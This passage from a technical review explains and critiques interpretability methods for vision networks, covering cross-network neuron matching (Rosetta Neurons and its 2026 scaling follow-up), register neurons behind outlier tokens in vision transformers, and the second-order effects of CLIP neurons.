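The method compares activations position by position, so it can distinguish neurons that a comparison of image averages would confuse. For example, in two images with two cells each, a neuron that responds to skiers might have the values (0, 4) and (0, 0), and one that responds to snow might have (4, 0) and (0, 0). Both neurons have image averages of 2 and 0, which correlate perfectly, but their correlation across the four cells is −0.33.

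The measure is sensitive to extreme values, though. If a fifth cell has the value 100 for both neurons, their correlation rises from −0.33 to 0.998, and the other four cells hardly matter. Outlier tokens could have this effect in transformers if they fall in the same cells in both networks. Image borders could also produce false matches, because many networks have neurons that respond to padding and the border is in the same place in every image.

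Differences in resolution, by contrast, can lower the correlation between neurons that respond to the same feature. Suppose a convolutional neuron on a 56 by 56 grid is active in exactly one cell for each bird's eye, while a ViT neuron on a 14 by 14 grid is active at the patch that contains the eye. Each patch covers 16 of the finer cells. If its value is copied to all 16, the correlation is only about 0.25, although both neurons respond to the same eyes and nothing else. Bilinear enlargement changes the figure somewhat but does not remove the problem. A low correlation between a fine map and a coarse one is therefore weak evidence that the neurons differ.

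### Mutual nearest neighbours and shared concepts

A high correlation is not enough for a match, because some neurons correlate moderately well with almost everything. A neuron that is active on any foreground object may be the best available match for hundreds of more specific neurons. Step 5 filters out most of these pairs by requiring matches to be mutual.

Suppose neuron A1 has correlations of 0.8 with B1 and 0.5 with B2, while A2 has 0.7 with B1 and 0.4 with B2. B1 is the best match for both A1 and A2, but B1's own best match is A1. If only each neuron's best match counts ($K=1$), the procedure keeps A1–B1 and drops A2–B1, despite the correlation of 0.7. *Rosetta Neurons* uses $K=5$, so each neuron can have up to five partners. The rule depends only on rank and sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can be each other's best match and still have quite different maps.

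In step 6, the GAN neuron acts as the link. If it matches one neuron in the ResNet and another in the ViT, all three form a Rosetta Neuron, although the procedure has not compared the ResNet neuron with the ViT neuron directly. Correlation does not carry over automatically from one pair to the next. Given correlations $r_{GA}$ and $r_{GB}$ with the GAN neuron, the only guarantee is

$$r_{AB} \geq r_{GA}\,r_{GB} - \sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{GB}^2)}$$

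If a ResNet neuron and a ViT neuron each correlate at 0.9 with the same third neuron, they must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. If the two correlations are 0.7, the lower limit is −0.02, so they might be unrelated. Their correlation will usually be above the limit, but finding it for a particular pair requires computing it.

The GAN often has several neurons for the same thing, such as edges or faces. Step 7 matches the GAN with itself and groups neurons that are mutual neighbours. From 1,600 generated images, this typically gave around 50 concepts for each dataset. For the ImageNet class "tench", a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, the concepts include the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, and also contours, shading and skin tone. The method can find such patterns without a list made in advance, an advantage over Network Dissection, but a person still has to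 look at the maps to say what each group has in common.

Dravid and colleagues list the layer and number of each neuron in four of their groups. The table shows the entries for four of the networks, with layers numbered from 0 in the two ViTs.

| Group | StyleGAN2 | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT | MAE ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (red colour) | Layer 9, unit 9 | Layer 1, unit 46 | Layer 0, unit 131 | Layer 1, unit 2949 |
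| 2 | Layer 6, unit 419 | Layer 2, unit 707 | Layer 6, unit 2006 | Layer 7, unit 725 |
| 3 | Layer 5, unit 56 | Layer 2, unit 156 | Layer 8, unit 1524 | Layer 11, unit 2126 |
| 4 | Layer 6, unit 117 | Layer 2, unit 986 | Layer 10, unit 2099 | Layer 9, unit 591 |

The ViT neurons must be hidden MLP units, because unit numbers such as 2949 are too high for a token of 768 numbers. Group 3 lies in an earlier layer than group 4 in the DINO network but in a later one in the MAE network, so a search that paired layers by relative depth could have missed one or both groups. The MAE neuron in group 3 is in the last of 12 blocks, where Ghiasi and colleagues found nearly uniform maps in a ViT trained on labels. This neuron probably still has a localised map, because a uniform map could not correlate well with a localised one. It is a single neuron, selected because it matched, but it fits the idea that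 late blocks behave differently in networks trained without labels.

Some of the dictionaries cover a single ImageNet class, so a match in them is evidence only that two neurons respond similarly to images of that class. If every image showed a car, InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron could correlate almost perfectly with a pure car detector. Repeating the comparison on a varied set of images would reveal the difference.

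### Editing a picture through its matched maps

The GAN can also be used to draw what a matched pair of neurons has in common. *Rosetta Neurons* describes a search for latent codes whose images reproduce a given activation map in the GAN neuron. Starting from several random codes produces several images, and whatever they share is a candidate for the neuron's meaning. In group 1, the photograph shows a hat, but the generated images are just red in that place. The researchers therefore chose the label "red colour" rather than "hat", a distinction the heatmap alone could not have supported.

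The same search can edit a picture. To move an object, *Rosetta Neurons* shifts the maps of all matched neurons and looks for a latent code that reproduces the shifted maps. To remove or reduce something, it lowers the activations in one or two maps. These edits emptied a glass of beer, reduced the water in a fountain and took the food off a plate, each in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

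These edits are weaker evidence about the neurons than they appear to be, because a new latent code changes activity throughout the GAN, not only in the selected neurons. The edit shows that the GAN can produce a picture in which the neuron is inactive and the beer is missing, but not that silencing the neuron removes the beer. Bau and colleagues silenced neurons directly in their experiment with trees and churches. Dravid and colleagues also tried direct changes, but these caused visible flaws in large GANs trained on varied images, so the researchers searched for a latent code instead.

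The researchers tested the matches by using them to reconstruct photographs. They searched for a latent code whose image resembled a given photograph, adding a reward for agreement between matched maps. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using matches across all networks raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels, which corresponds to roughly 28% less squared error. It also improved LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference where lower is better, from 0.48 to 0.46. Using only the matches with the CLIP ResNet gave a better LPIPS score of 0.44. The maps evidently contain useful information about layout, but the comparison doesn't include a reward based on arbitrary pairs of neurons, so it cannot show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right partners.

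The method failed on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. Dravid and colleagues suspected that the noisy image fed into each step affects the result more than any single neuron does.

### How the number of matches grows with network size

Three years later, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used matching to answer a different question: whether larger networks have more neurons in common. They studied language models as well, but the vision experiments are the relevant ones here. These differ from the earlier work in several ways:

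| | 2023 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that read images | ResNet-50s and ViTs | ViTs only |
| Networks that generate images | GANs | One-step diffusion transformers |
| Images | 1,600 | 50,000 |
| Neighbours allowed per neuron | 5 | 1 |
| Result reported | About 50 shared concepts per dataset | Number of matched neurons at each size |

The one-step diffusion models turn noise into an image in a single pass, which avoids the chain of noisy inputs that the researchers suspected had caused the earlier failure. The 50,000 images are spread evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a match has to hold across very different subjects. The networks that take images as input come from three families: OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP; DINOv2, a successor to DINO; and Pixio, whose training resembles that of MAE. They range from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

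Before comparing two transformers, the researchers remove the CLS token and any register tokens, which don't correspond to image patches, and enlarge the smaller map as before. For example, on a 224-pixel image, a network with 14-pixel patches has a 16 by 16 grid and one with 16-pixel patches has a 14 by 14 grid, so the second network's maps are enlarged to 16 by 16.

Matching even two of the smallest networks takes about half an hour on eight data-centre graphics processors. Each network has about 40,000 neurons, which makes 1.6 billion pairs, and each correlation is computed over millions of cells.

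For each pair of families, Dravid and colleagues matched networks of similar size and plotted the number of matches against $x$, the average number of neurons in the two networks. The points closely follow a power law:

$$\text{matches} = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about 40% of its former value. Across the range studied, from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, the exponents imply roughly four to seven times as many matches, with the matched share falling to between about a quarter and just under half of its initial value. Larger networks therefore have more neurons in common, but a randomly chosen neuron is less likely to have a counterpart.

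The fitted lines account for about 99% of the variation on logarithmic axes ($R^2 \approx 0.99$). But the curves for DINOv2 use only three network sizes, and a line with two adjustable parameters will usually fit three steadily rising points well. The other curves use five sizes, but the generator also changes from one model family to another along them, so size is not the only difference between the points. The agreement between exponents across several pairs of families is more persuasive than any single fit.

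The newer DINOv3 did not follow the power law, and its number of matches did not rise consistently with size. Dravid and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this is due to a change in its training that pushes intermediate representations to keep statistics from earlier in training. The power law therefore describes particular families of networks and cannot be assumed for a new one.

It is unknown whether larger convolutional networks share a smaller proportion of their neurons with other networks. Every vision network in the 2026 study is a transformer, and the earlier study matched ResNet-50s with ViTs but did not vary their size.

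### Checks on the matching procedure

A larger network has more candidates for each match, so the counts might have grown even if the networks had nothing in common. This is a serious concern because the matching rule sets no minimum correlation. Two neurons are mutual nearest neighbours if their correlation is the highest of the $2N-1$ values in its row and column of the correlation matrix. If the correlations between two sets of $N$ neurons were independent random numbers, each pair would have a $1/(2N-1)$ chance of meeting this condition. Across all $N^2$ pairs, chance alone would produce about $N/2$ matches, enough to include half the neurons in each set.

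Two controls show that this does not happen. In the first, Dravid and colleagues applied the procedure to untrained networks with random weights and found few matches and no consistent growth with size. In the second, they used trained networks but shuffled the positions of one network's activations before computing the correlations. This kept each neuron's values but broke their link to particular places in the images. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without the power law.

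These numbers are probably so far below $N/2$ because neurons within a network resemble one another. When their correlations rise and fall together, the same few neurons rank first on most lists, so few choices are mutual. The controls make it very unlikely that the procedure itself produces the power law, but they do not show that every match in a trained network is good. The correlations of trained neurons on properly aligned images may be less interdependent than those in the controls, which would allow more weak mutual matches. Reporting the distribution of matched correlations, or repeating the count with a minimum correlation, would address this.

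In checks on the choice of settings, allowing more neighbours per neuron produced more matches between the diffusion models and OpenCLIP, but the exponent stayed in a narrow range. For one pair of networks, the set of matches stabilised as the number of images approached 50,000. Matches were spread over many layers, with no depth profile common to all sizes.

Generated images could be a problem because the networks that process them had mostly learned from real photographs. To measure the effect, the researchers matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2, neither of which needs a generator, once on photographs and once on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many matches as the real set. The number of matches found with both sets, divided by the number found with either, was roughly 0.8. For every 100 matches found with photographs, generated images therefore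 gave about 86 of the same matches and 7 others. The effect on the total is small, but a study of one particular neuron should check its match on photographs too.

### Why the share might shrink

Dravid and colleagues propose an explanation based on superposition. Suppose the data contain more features worth representing than the network has neurons. Some features, such as edges, reduce errors in many images, while others help with only a few. The network can devote a neuron almost entirely to one feature or mix many features in the same neurons.

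The same features should be most important in two networks trained on similar data, so neurons devoted to these features will have similar maps. Other neurons mix minor features, and because there are many equally good ways to combine them, two networks are unlikely to have the same mixtures. Matches therefore come mainly from neurons that respond mostly to one feature.

The model gives each feature an isolation score $s$, the strength of the feature in its cleanest neuron relative to everything else in that neuron. If both networks isolate the feature equally well, and the rest of each neuron's activity is unrelated, the correlation between the two neurons is

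$$r = \frac{s}{1+s}$$

The correlation is 0.5 when the feature and the interference have equal variance ($s = 1$), and 0.9 when the feature's variance is nine times as large.

A network with $N$ neurons has a total isolation budget proportional to $N$, which it has to divide among the features. Making a mixed feature cleaner helps a lot at first, but further improvement brings less and less. The model also assumes that importance falls with rank as a power law, so that the feature in place $r$ has an importance proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ greater than 1. The best use of a larger budget is then to do two things at once: isolate some additional features, and make those already isolated even cleaner. Because part of the budget goes into the second, the number of features clean enough to match grows more slowly than the network:

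$$\text{matches} \propto N^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 2$, for example, a network needs four times as many neurons to double its matches. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to values of $\beta$ from 2 down to about 1.4.

The model offers a simple explanation for the shrinking share, but its agreement with the measured curves is not a strong test, because no one has measured $\beta$ separately for these images and, for any exponent between 0 and 1, some $\beta$ above 1 will reproduce it. A simulation recovered the predicted exponents, but its artificial neurons already had the isolation scores that the model prescribes. The simulation therefore shows that correlation matching can detect such a pattern if it exists, but not whether real networks divide their capacity this way. The DINOv3 results suggest that the explanation needs at least one more factor, the training method.

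The model also predicts that as networks grow, matched neurons will become cleaner and the remaining neurons more mixed, regardless of the exact value of $\beta$. Dravid and colleagues call this the Neuron Polarization Effect.

### GPT-5.4 as a judge of single meanings

To test the prediction, the researchers used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, to judge whether each neuron has one meaning. For each neuron, they averaged the activation map over all patches and selected the 20 images with the highest averages. They gave GPT-5.4 these images with their activation maps and overlays, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them. For each network size, it judged five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 unmatched ones.

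In OpenCLIP, as network size increased, the proportion of neurons judged monosemantic rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. DINOv2 and the diffusion models showed the same trends.

Selection could explain part of this result. The matched share shrinks as networks grow, so if the cleanest neurons always match first, the matched group's average quality would rise even if the neurons as a whole had not changed. But the unmatched group would then include more fairly clean neurons, and its average should rise too. It fell, so this kind of selection cannot be the whole explanation.

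A test on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 checked how reliable GPT-5.4 is as a judge. GPT-5.4 saw a neuron's 20 top images with their maps, then had to pick out which of ten new images, shown without maps, activate the neuron. Five of these were the next highest in the ranking, and five came from the lower half. It classified 79% correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing, and found about 3.5 of the five activating images on average, so it evidently extracts something useful from the maps. However, the test is fairly easy because it leaves out images of middling activation. It also measures prediction, while in the main experiment GPT-5.4 judges whether the neuron has one meaning. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be easy to predict even though it has two meanings.

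The verdict depends on the level of description. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if the category is "mammals" and two if the categories are species. They told GPT-5.4 that different objects may share a texture or shape that is hard to name, which makes a positive verdict easier to reach. Fewer neurons passed when they gave the judge more images, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained stable. Ranking images by average activation over patches also favours patterns that fill the frame.

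For these reasons, the percentages are weak evidence of how many neurons have a single meaning. The trends are more trustworthy because every group had the same judge and instructions. They would still be misleading if the features of large networks were harder for GPT-5.4 to recognise for a reason other than mixing, such as greater subtlety. The study reports no comparison with human judges, though people have taken similar prediction tests on other networks.

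The 2026 study's most direct test of a single matched neuron comes from a language model. A neuron selected on general text was used to rank functions from a separate collection of code in six programming languages. The highest-ranked functions were almost exactly the JavaScript ones (F1 score 0.98), while an unmatched neuron that had also appeared to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09. The test covers only two neurons, but it uses new data and known labels. A similar test of vision neurons would be easy to set up, for instance with outlined objects instead of programming languages.

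### Do matched neurons do the same thing?

A high correlation between two maps shows that the neurons are active at the same places, but does not prove that they detect the same thing, let alone that they have the same effect in their networks.

Two matched neurons may be responding to different properties of the same region. If every hat in the images is red, a neuron for hats and a neuron for red will have almost the same map. More images can separate these two, but some properties nearly always occur together. Dravid and colleagues also show a picture of a briard, a breed of sheepdog, whose tongue is not visible. A neuron in StyleGAN-XL and its match in the DINO ResNet are still both active where the tongue would normally be, possibly because both respond to the surroundings of a tongue. This shared activity counts as agreement when the correlation is calculated. Two networks trained on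 similar photographs can learn the same misleading cue, so neurons that match can still be labelled wrongly.

Neurons that detect the same thing can affect their networks' outputs differently. In one network, the neuron's outgoing weights may raise the score for "dog", while in another they may lower the score for "wolf" or barely affect the output. The matching procedure uses only the activations, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

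Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examine the relation between activity and function mathematically. They study networks with two layers and no nonlinearity, where the hidden values are $h = W_1 x$ and the output is $W_2 h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, the replacements

$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

change the hidden values but leave the output as it was. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons and outputs their sum, $h_1 + h_2$. For hidden values of 3 and 1, the output is 4. A second network could instead compute $h_1 + h_2$ in its first hidden neuron and $h_1 - h_2$ in its second, which gives 4 and 2, and output only the first. The two networks give the same answer to every input with different hidden neurons. A third network could have the same hidden neurons as the first and output $h_1 - h_2$. Its maps would match those of the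 first network perfectly, although it computes something else.

Braun and colleagues found the same separation in simulations of nonlinear networks. They also found that networks whose output must be robust to small random changes in their weights have to use representations that reflect the task, which reduces this freedom. But their analysis compares whole layers and, like CKA, ignores rotation. Even under the strictest conditions they consider, the layers of two linear networks may match completely by this measure without any of their individual neurons matching.

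Two networks may spread the same information over their neurons in different ways, so the absence of a match is weak evidence that they differ in function. The many matches reported in Rosetta Neurons need an explanation, since solving the same task does not by itself force networks to use the same axes. The matches probably arise partly because ReLU or GELU acts on each neuron separately.

A direct test of function would transfer activity from one network to the other. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, describe such a test for concepts, which in their method are combinations of neurons. They first use the activations of network 2 to predict how strongly a concept is present in network 1. Then they replace the real values with the predicted ones, rebuild the activations of network 1 and pass them to its classifier.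 If the outputs change much more than they do with values predicted from network 1 itself, network 2 lacks something that network 1 uses. They compare pairs such as a ResNet-50 with a ViT, and DINO with MAE, and report that some differences between networks come from concepts that one network has and the other represents poorly. Rosetta Neurons cannot reveal such concepts, because the method keeps only what the networks share.

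Neither Rosetta study includes a replacement test for single neurons. In the four-cell example, such a test would rescale the second map, (1, 1, 2, 6), to the mean and spread of the first, which gives about (0.3, 0.3, 1.1, 4.3). These values would then replace (0, 0, 2, 4) in the first network, and the rest of the network would run as usual. Most single neurons have little influence on the final answer, so an unchanged answer would not by itself show that the maps are interchangeable. The test would also need two controls, replacing the first map with its mean value and with the map of an unrelated neuron. If both controls clearly worsen the answer and the matched map does not, the matched map contains the information that the rest of the first network uses from that neuron. Showing that the second network uses its own neuron for the same purpose would also require the reverse replacement.

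## Register neurons: bright patches that do not mark image content

In many vision transformers, a few neurons are highly active on scattered patches of sky, wall or other plain background. These patches look no different from their neighbours. The network uses the activity for internal calculations, so the bright cells in an activation map do not mark an object.

### Outlier tokens

The bright cells coincide with outlier tokens, which Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) described in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They had noticed that a method for finding objects without labels worked well with DINO but poorly with its successor, DINOv2. The two networks differed in the norms of their patch tokens. The norm is the length of the token's vector:

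$$\lVert z \rVert = \sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_D^2}$$

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. Typical outliers had about ten times the norm of other tokens. On a grid of 16 by 16 patches, 2.37% is about six patches per image. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. They tended to occur on patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, which explains why they are common on plain backgrounds. They were also more frequent near the edges of the image, where photographs usually show less of their subject.

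To find out what the outliers contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes, simple models that try to predict something from a single token.

| Probe on the largest DINOv2 model | Ordinary token | Outlier token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
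| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

An outlier token therefore contains less information about its own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues suggest that the network learns to recognise patches with redundant content, discards that content and reuses their tokens to store global information.

The advantage on ImageNet is small here, but it was larger in other measurements. For the smaller DINOv2 ViT-L/14, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% from an outlier token, 73.3% from a patch at the centre of the image and 85.6% from the CLS token. Photographs usually have their subject near the centre, so a central patch should be harder to beat than a random one.

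To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues added register tokens to the input. These tokens correspond to no patch, start from a learned value and are discarded at the output. In networks trained with registers from the start, the patch outliers disappeared and the high norms moved to the registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2, although the researchers used four in most experiments.

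### Finding the neurons

Retraining a large network takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues looked for the source of the outliers in networks that already had them. In their main case, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they ran 1,000 ImageNet images through the network and recorded the highest patch norm after every attention step and every MLP layer. The outliers appeared after the MLP of layer 6 (the seventh block, since their algorithm counts from 0). After that, a large share of the CLS token's attention went to the outlier patches.

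Jiang and colleagues next averaged the activation of each MLP neuron in that layer, separately for the patch with the highest norm and for a random ordinary patch. At the highest-norm patch, most of the 3,072 neurons were close to zero, but fewer than ten were consistently high. They call such neurons register neurons.

The published maps of three such neurons are dark except for a few isolated cells, which match the high-norm outlier patches almost exactly. The researchers chose these neurons for their activity at the strongest outlier in each image, but they were active at the other outliers too. Some neurons in earlier layers have similar maps, although token norms are still normal there, so someone who checks only the norms in a neuron's own layer could miss its connection to the outliers.

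The search for register neurons can be automated in five steps:

1. Choose a set of $M$ images and a norm threshold, which is 75 for OpenCLIP ViT-B/16.
2. In each image $i$, find the set $O_i$ of patches whose token norms exceed the threshold.
3. For every neuron in layers 0 to 5, average the activation over the patches in $O_i$.
4. Average the results over all images.
5. Return the ten neurons with the highest averages.

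If $h_{i,p,k}$ is the value of neuron $k$ at patch $p$ of image $i$, its score is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} h_{i,p,k}$$

Suppose a neuron has the values 6 and 8 at the two outliers of one image, and 5 at the only outlier of another. The image averages are 7 and 5, and the score is their mean, 6. The published pseudocode divides by zero if an image has no outliers, so a program should skip such images.

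The score also does not account for the rest of the map. A neuron with the value 7 on every patch would rank above the one in the example, although its activation is unrelated to outliers. Subtracting each neuron's average over ordinary patches from its score would prevent this. The OpenCLIP neurons shown have sparse maps, which suggests that the problem did not affect them, but it could arise in another network.

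### Moving an outlier

Jiang and colleagues tested whether register neurons cause the outliers, since a match between two maps cannot establish this. During the forward pass, they copied each register neuron's highest value in the image to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero at all other patches. For example, if a neuron's values at five patches are (0.1, 7, 0, 4, 0.2) and the third patch is the target, the new values are (0, 0, 7, 0, 0).

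The outlier moved to the chosen patch. In the last layer, only that patch had a high norm and drew a large share of the CLS token's attention. The researchers could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart by choosing several target patches.

They repeated the intervention with the same number of randomly selected neurons in each layer. Moving these neurons' highest values to the target did not create an outlier there, and neither did giving them the register neurons' higher values, so a large activation is not enough by itself to create one.

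The difference comes from the neurons' outgoing weights. Several register neurons in layer 5 have large outgoing weights to the same few coordinates, including 408 and 579, while the random neurons examined do not. If five register neurons each have the value 7 at a patch and an outgoing weight of 2 to coordinate 579, together they add 70 to it, which is enough to give the token a very high norm.

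The method also worked on DINOv2 ViT-L/14. The model's outliers appear at the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons have disproportionately high activations. The researchers moved the outliers by editing 45 neurons across the layers up to that layer.

### What the network needs from them

Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activity to another token, removed the outliers but reduced OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%. Zero-shot accuracy is measured by matching images to class names without training a classifier. Jiang and colleagues describe the drop as about 20%; it is 15.7 percentage points, or 22% of the original accuracy.

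Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar dependence on extreme values when they removed individual activations from the network's hidden representation rather than MLP neurons. Zeroing the four largest activations in a very small ViT reduced its accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 71.7%.

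OpenCLIP can regain its accuracy without the information about the photograph that an outlier token contains. In another test, Jiang and colleagues zeroed the register neurons and gave every attention head an extra key and value to attend to. These were averages over 1,000 images, so they were the same for every photograph. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, and no outliers remained in any layer.

For this task, the network seems to need a fixed target for its attention more than a place to store information. This is probably because the attention weights in each head must add up to 1, even when no token contains information useful to that head. The probe results are compatible with this view, because a new classifier can read the class from an outlier token, but the network itself may not use that information. However, the test covers only one model and one task.

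Jiang and colleagues describe the neurons' role as independent of the image. This is true of the constant target, but the activation maps do depend on the image, because outliers fall mainly on patches that resemble their neighbours. "Active on redundant background" therefore fairly describes where such a neuron is active, but not what it does.

### Which networks have outliers

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the earlier measurements on more models. The table combines its results with one result from *DINOv3*.

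| Network without registers | Training | High-norm patch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | Self-supervised | No |
| DINOv2, Small and Base | Self-supervised | No |
| DINOv2, Large | Self-supervised | Very few |
| DINOv2, giant | Self-supervised | Yes |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Self-supervised | Yes |
| DeiT-III, Small | Labels | Long tail of high norms |
| DeiT-III, Huge | Labels | Yes |
| OpenCLIP, Base to giant | Captions | Yes |
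| PVTv2, smallest version | Labels | No |
| PVTv2, larger versions | Labels | Yes |
| Swin v2 | Labels | Yes, in clusters |

Whether outliers appear depends on more than model size. Within the DINOv2 family they occur only in large models, but OpenCLIP's Base model has higher norms than its much larger Huge model. Darcet and colleagues had already seen outliers in Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* also reports high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small, although Baxevanakis and colleagues found scattered noise in that model and no clearly separate group. The training method evidently matters, but neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues could identify the cause.

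The storage interpretation fits plain ViTs better than the two hierarchical transformers in the study. In Swin, high-norm tokens cluster on coherent regions of the image. A probe reconstructed the pixels of these patches slightly better than those of ordinary patches, the reverse of the result for DINOv2.

In PVTv2, a transformer whose grid shrinks from stage to stage, a probe identified the position of every high-norm token correctly, compared with 37.84% of ordinary tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to PVTv2's convolutions, which help preserve positions, but there may be a simpler explanation. They classed the top 2% of tokens as high-norm, which is about one per image on PVTv2's final grid of 7 by 7 cells. If that token always fell in the same cell, the probe could score 100% by always predicting that cell. Plotting the positions of the high-norm tokens would show whether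 it did.

A top-2% rule flags "outliers" in any network, even one with no unusual norms. Looking for outliers only in attention maps can also mislead. In DINOv2 Large, Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches that received extreme attention but had ordinary norms.

There is little evidence on convolutional networks. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) lists three ResNets, one trained on labels, one with DINO and one with OpenCLIP, as having no high-norm tokens. It lists the ViTs trained on labels and with OpenCLIP as having them. Fahradyan and colleagues found a few extreme activations in a small ResNet trained on tiny images, and these grew gradually with each layer. They did not show that these activations fall on background regions or act as registers.

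Neither study searched convolutional channels for register neurons. There is also less reason to expect them, because a ResNet has no attention weights that need a target. In convolutional maps, padding is a better-established cause of bright cells that do not mark an object.

### Reading and repairing the maps

If a neuron has values of up to 3 on a dog and 30 at one outlier patch, a colour scale from 0 to 30 shows the dog at no more than 10% of full brightness, so the neuron may seem inactive on the dog.

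Clipping the scale at a high percentile does not always help. If outliers make up 2% of patches, the 99.9th percentile may itself be an outlier value. Lowering the limit enough to exclude the outliers could also clip many genuine responses. It is better to identify the outlier patches by their token norms, leave them out when setting the scale, and mark them in grey so that readers do not mistake them for zeros.

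Ordinary neurons in later layers can have extreme cells too, because their inputs include the token's very large coordinates. For example, if such a coordinate is still 20 after layer normalisation and a neuron gives it a weight of 0.4, it contributes 8 to the neuron's sum. If all other coordinates together contribute between −1 and 1, the neuron will be strongly active whatever the patch shows. With a weight of −0.4, it will be almost inactive, again largely regardless of the patch's content.

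A dark cell at an outlier patch is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is absent. Jiang and colleagues showed that outlier patches lose image content by testing CLIP on photographs with a misleading word written on them. The word made CLIP choose the wrong label in 50.5% of cases. Moving outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text with its average colour (7.6%), so the network could evidently no longer make much use of the text.

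Drawing a neuron's map beside a map of token norms from a later layer, after the outliers have formed, helps to show whether it is a register neuron. If the bright cells coincide in many different photographs, it probably is. A histogram of norms over many images is a useful first check, since two separate peaks indicate that the network has outliers.

One photograph may not distinguish a register neuron from a neuron that detects sky, because both can be bright on plain sky. The sky neuron should be bright across most of the sky and dark on a blank wall, whereas a register neuron is bright on only a few patches of either. If doubt remains, the suspected register neurons can be tested as a group by moving their activity to other patches and checking whether the high norms move too.

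The same intervention can clear the outliers from the image. Jiang and colleagues add one token that starts as all zeros, write the register neurons' highest values there and set those neurons to zero on every patch. They call this token a test-time register. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include outliers that already exist in a network that has not been retrained.

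With the added token, the patch outliers disappeared and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 kept its zero-shot accuracy of 71.3%. Its attention maps matched outlined objects better by mean IoU, which rose from 34.7% to 40.0%, but pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. In DINOv2, the success rate of unsupervised object discovery on one dataset rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a version trained with registers. OpenCLIP's rate on the same dataset hardly changed.

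The maps of the register neurons become blank on the image, because the intervention sets them to zero there. Jiang and colleagues do not report how the maps of ordinary MLP neurons change. Those maps should change most at the former outlier patches, where the extreme inputs are gone, and probably less elsewhere. In Darcet and colleagues' tests, a probe predicted the positions of ordinary patches about equally well in networks trained without registers (66.3%) and with them (65.8%).

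Those networks were trained separately, so their neurons do not correspond one to one. A test-time register leaves the weights unchanged, so we can compare each neuron's map before and after adding the register.

A map can be bright on the background even without high-norm outliers. Shi and colleagues measured how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lay inside the object's bounding box. The rate was 42.7% for an ordinary ViT and 41.5% for one whose registers had removed the high norms.

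## CLIP neurons: where a neuron fires and what it changes

An activation map shows a neuron's value at each patch, but not how much that value affects the output. A bright patch may have no effect on later layers. Switching a neuron off, as Bau and colleagues did in a scene classifier, measures its total effect but doesn't show how that effect reaches the output. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced how this happens for the MLP neurons of CLIP's vision transformer.

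CLIP suits this analysis because images and captions share one vector space. The network multiplies the final CLS token by a matrix $P$ to get the image's vector. A neuron's contribution to this vector lies in the same space, so researchers can compare it with words.

### Three routes to the output

At patch $p$, neuron $k$ adds its value $h_{p,k}$ times its outgoing weights $v_k$ to the token. The direct, or first-order, effect is the part that stays in the residual stream until the end. Since CLIP's output uses only the CLS token, this effect is $P\,h_{\mathrm{CLS},k}\,v_k$, and activations on the image patches have no direct effect. A heatmap shows those patch activations but leaves out $h_{\mathrm{CLS},k}$. In CLIP, the direct effects of MLP layers are nearly the same for every image.

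Activity on the patches has to reach the CLS token through attention. The second-order effect counts what later attention heads copy from all tokens into the CLS token, and follows it from there straight to the output:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{l}\sum_{j}\sum_{p} \big(h_{p,k}\, a_p^{l,j}\big)\big(P\,W^{l,j} v_k\big)$$

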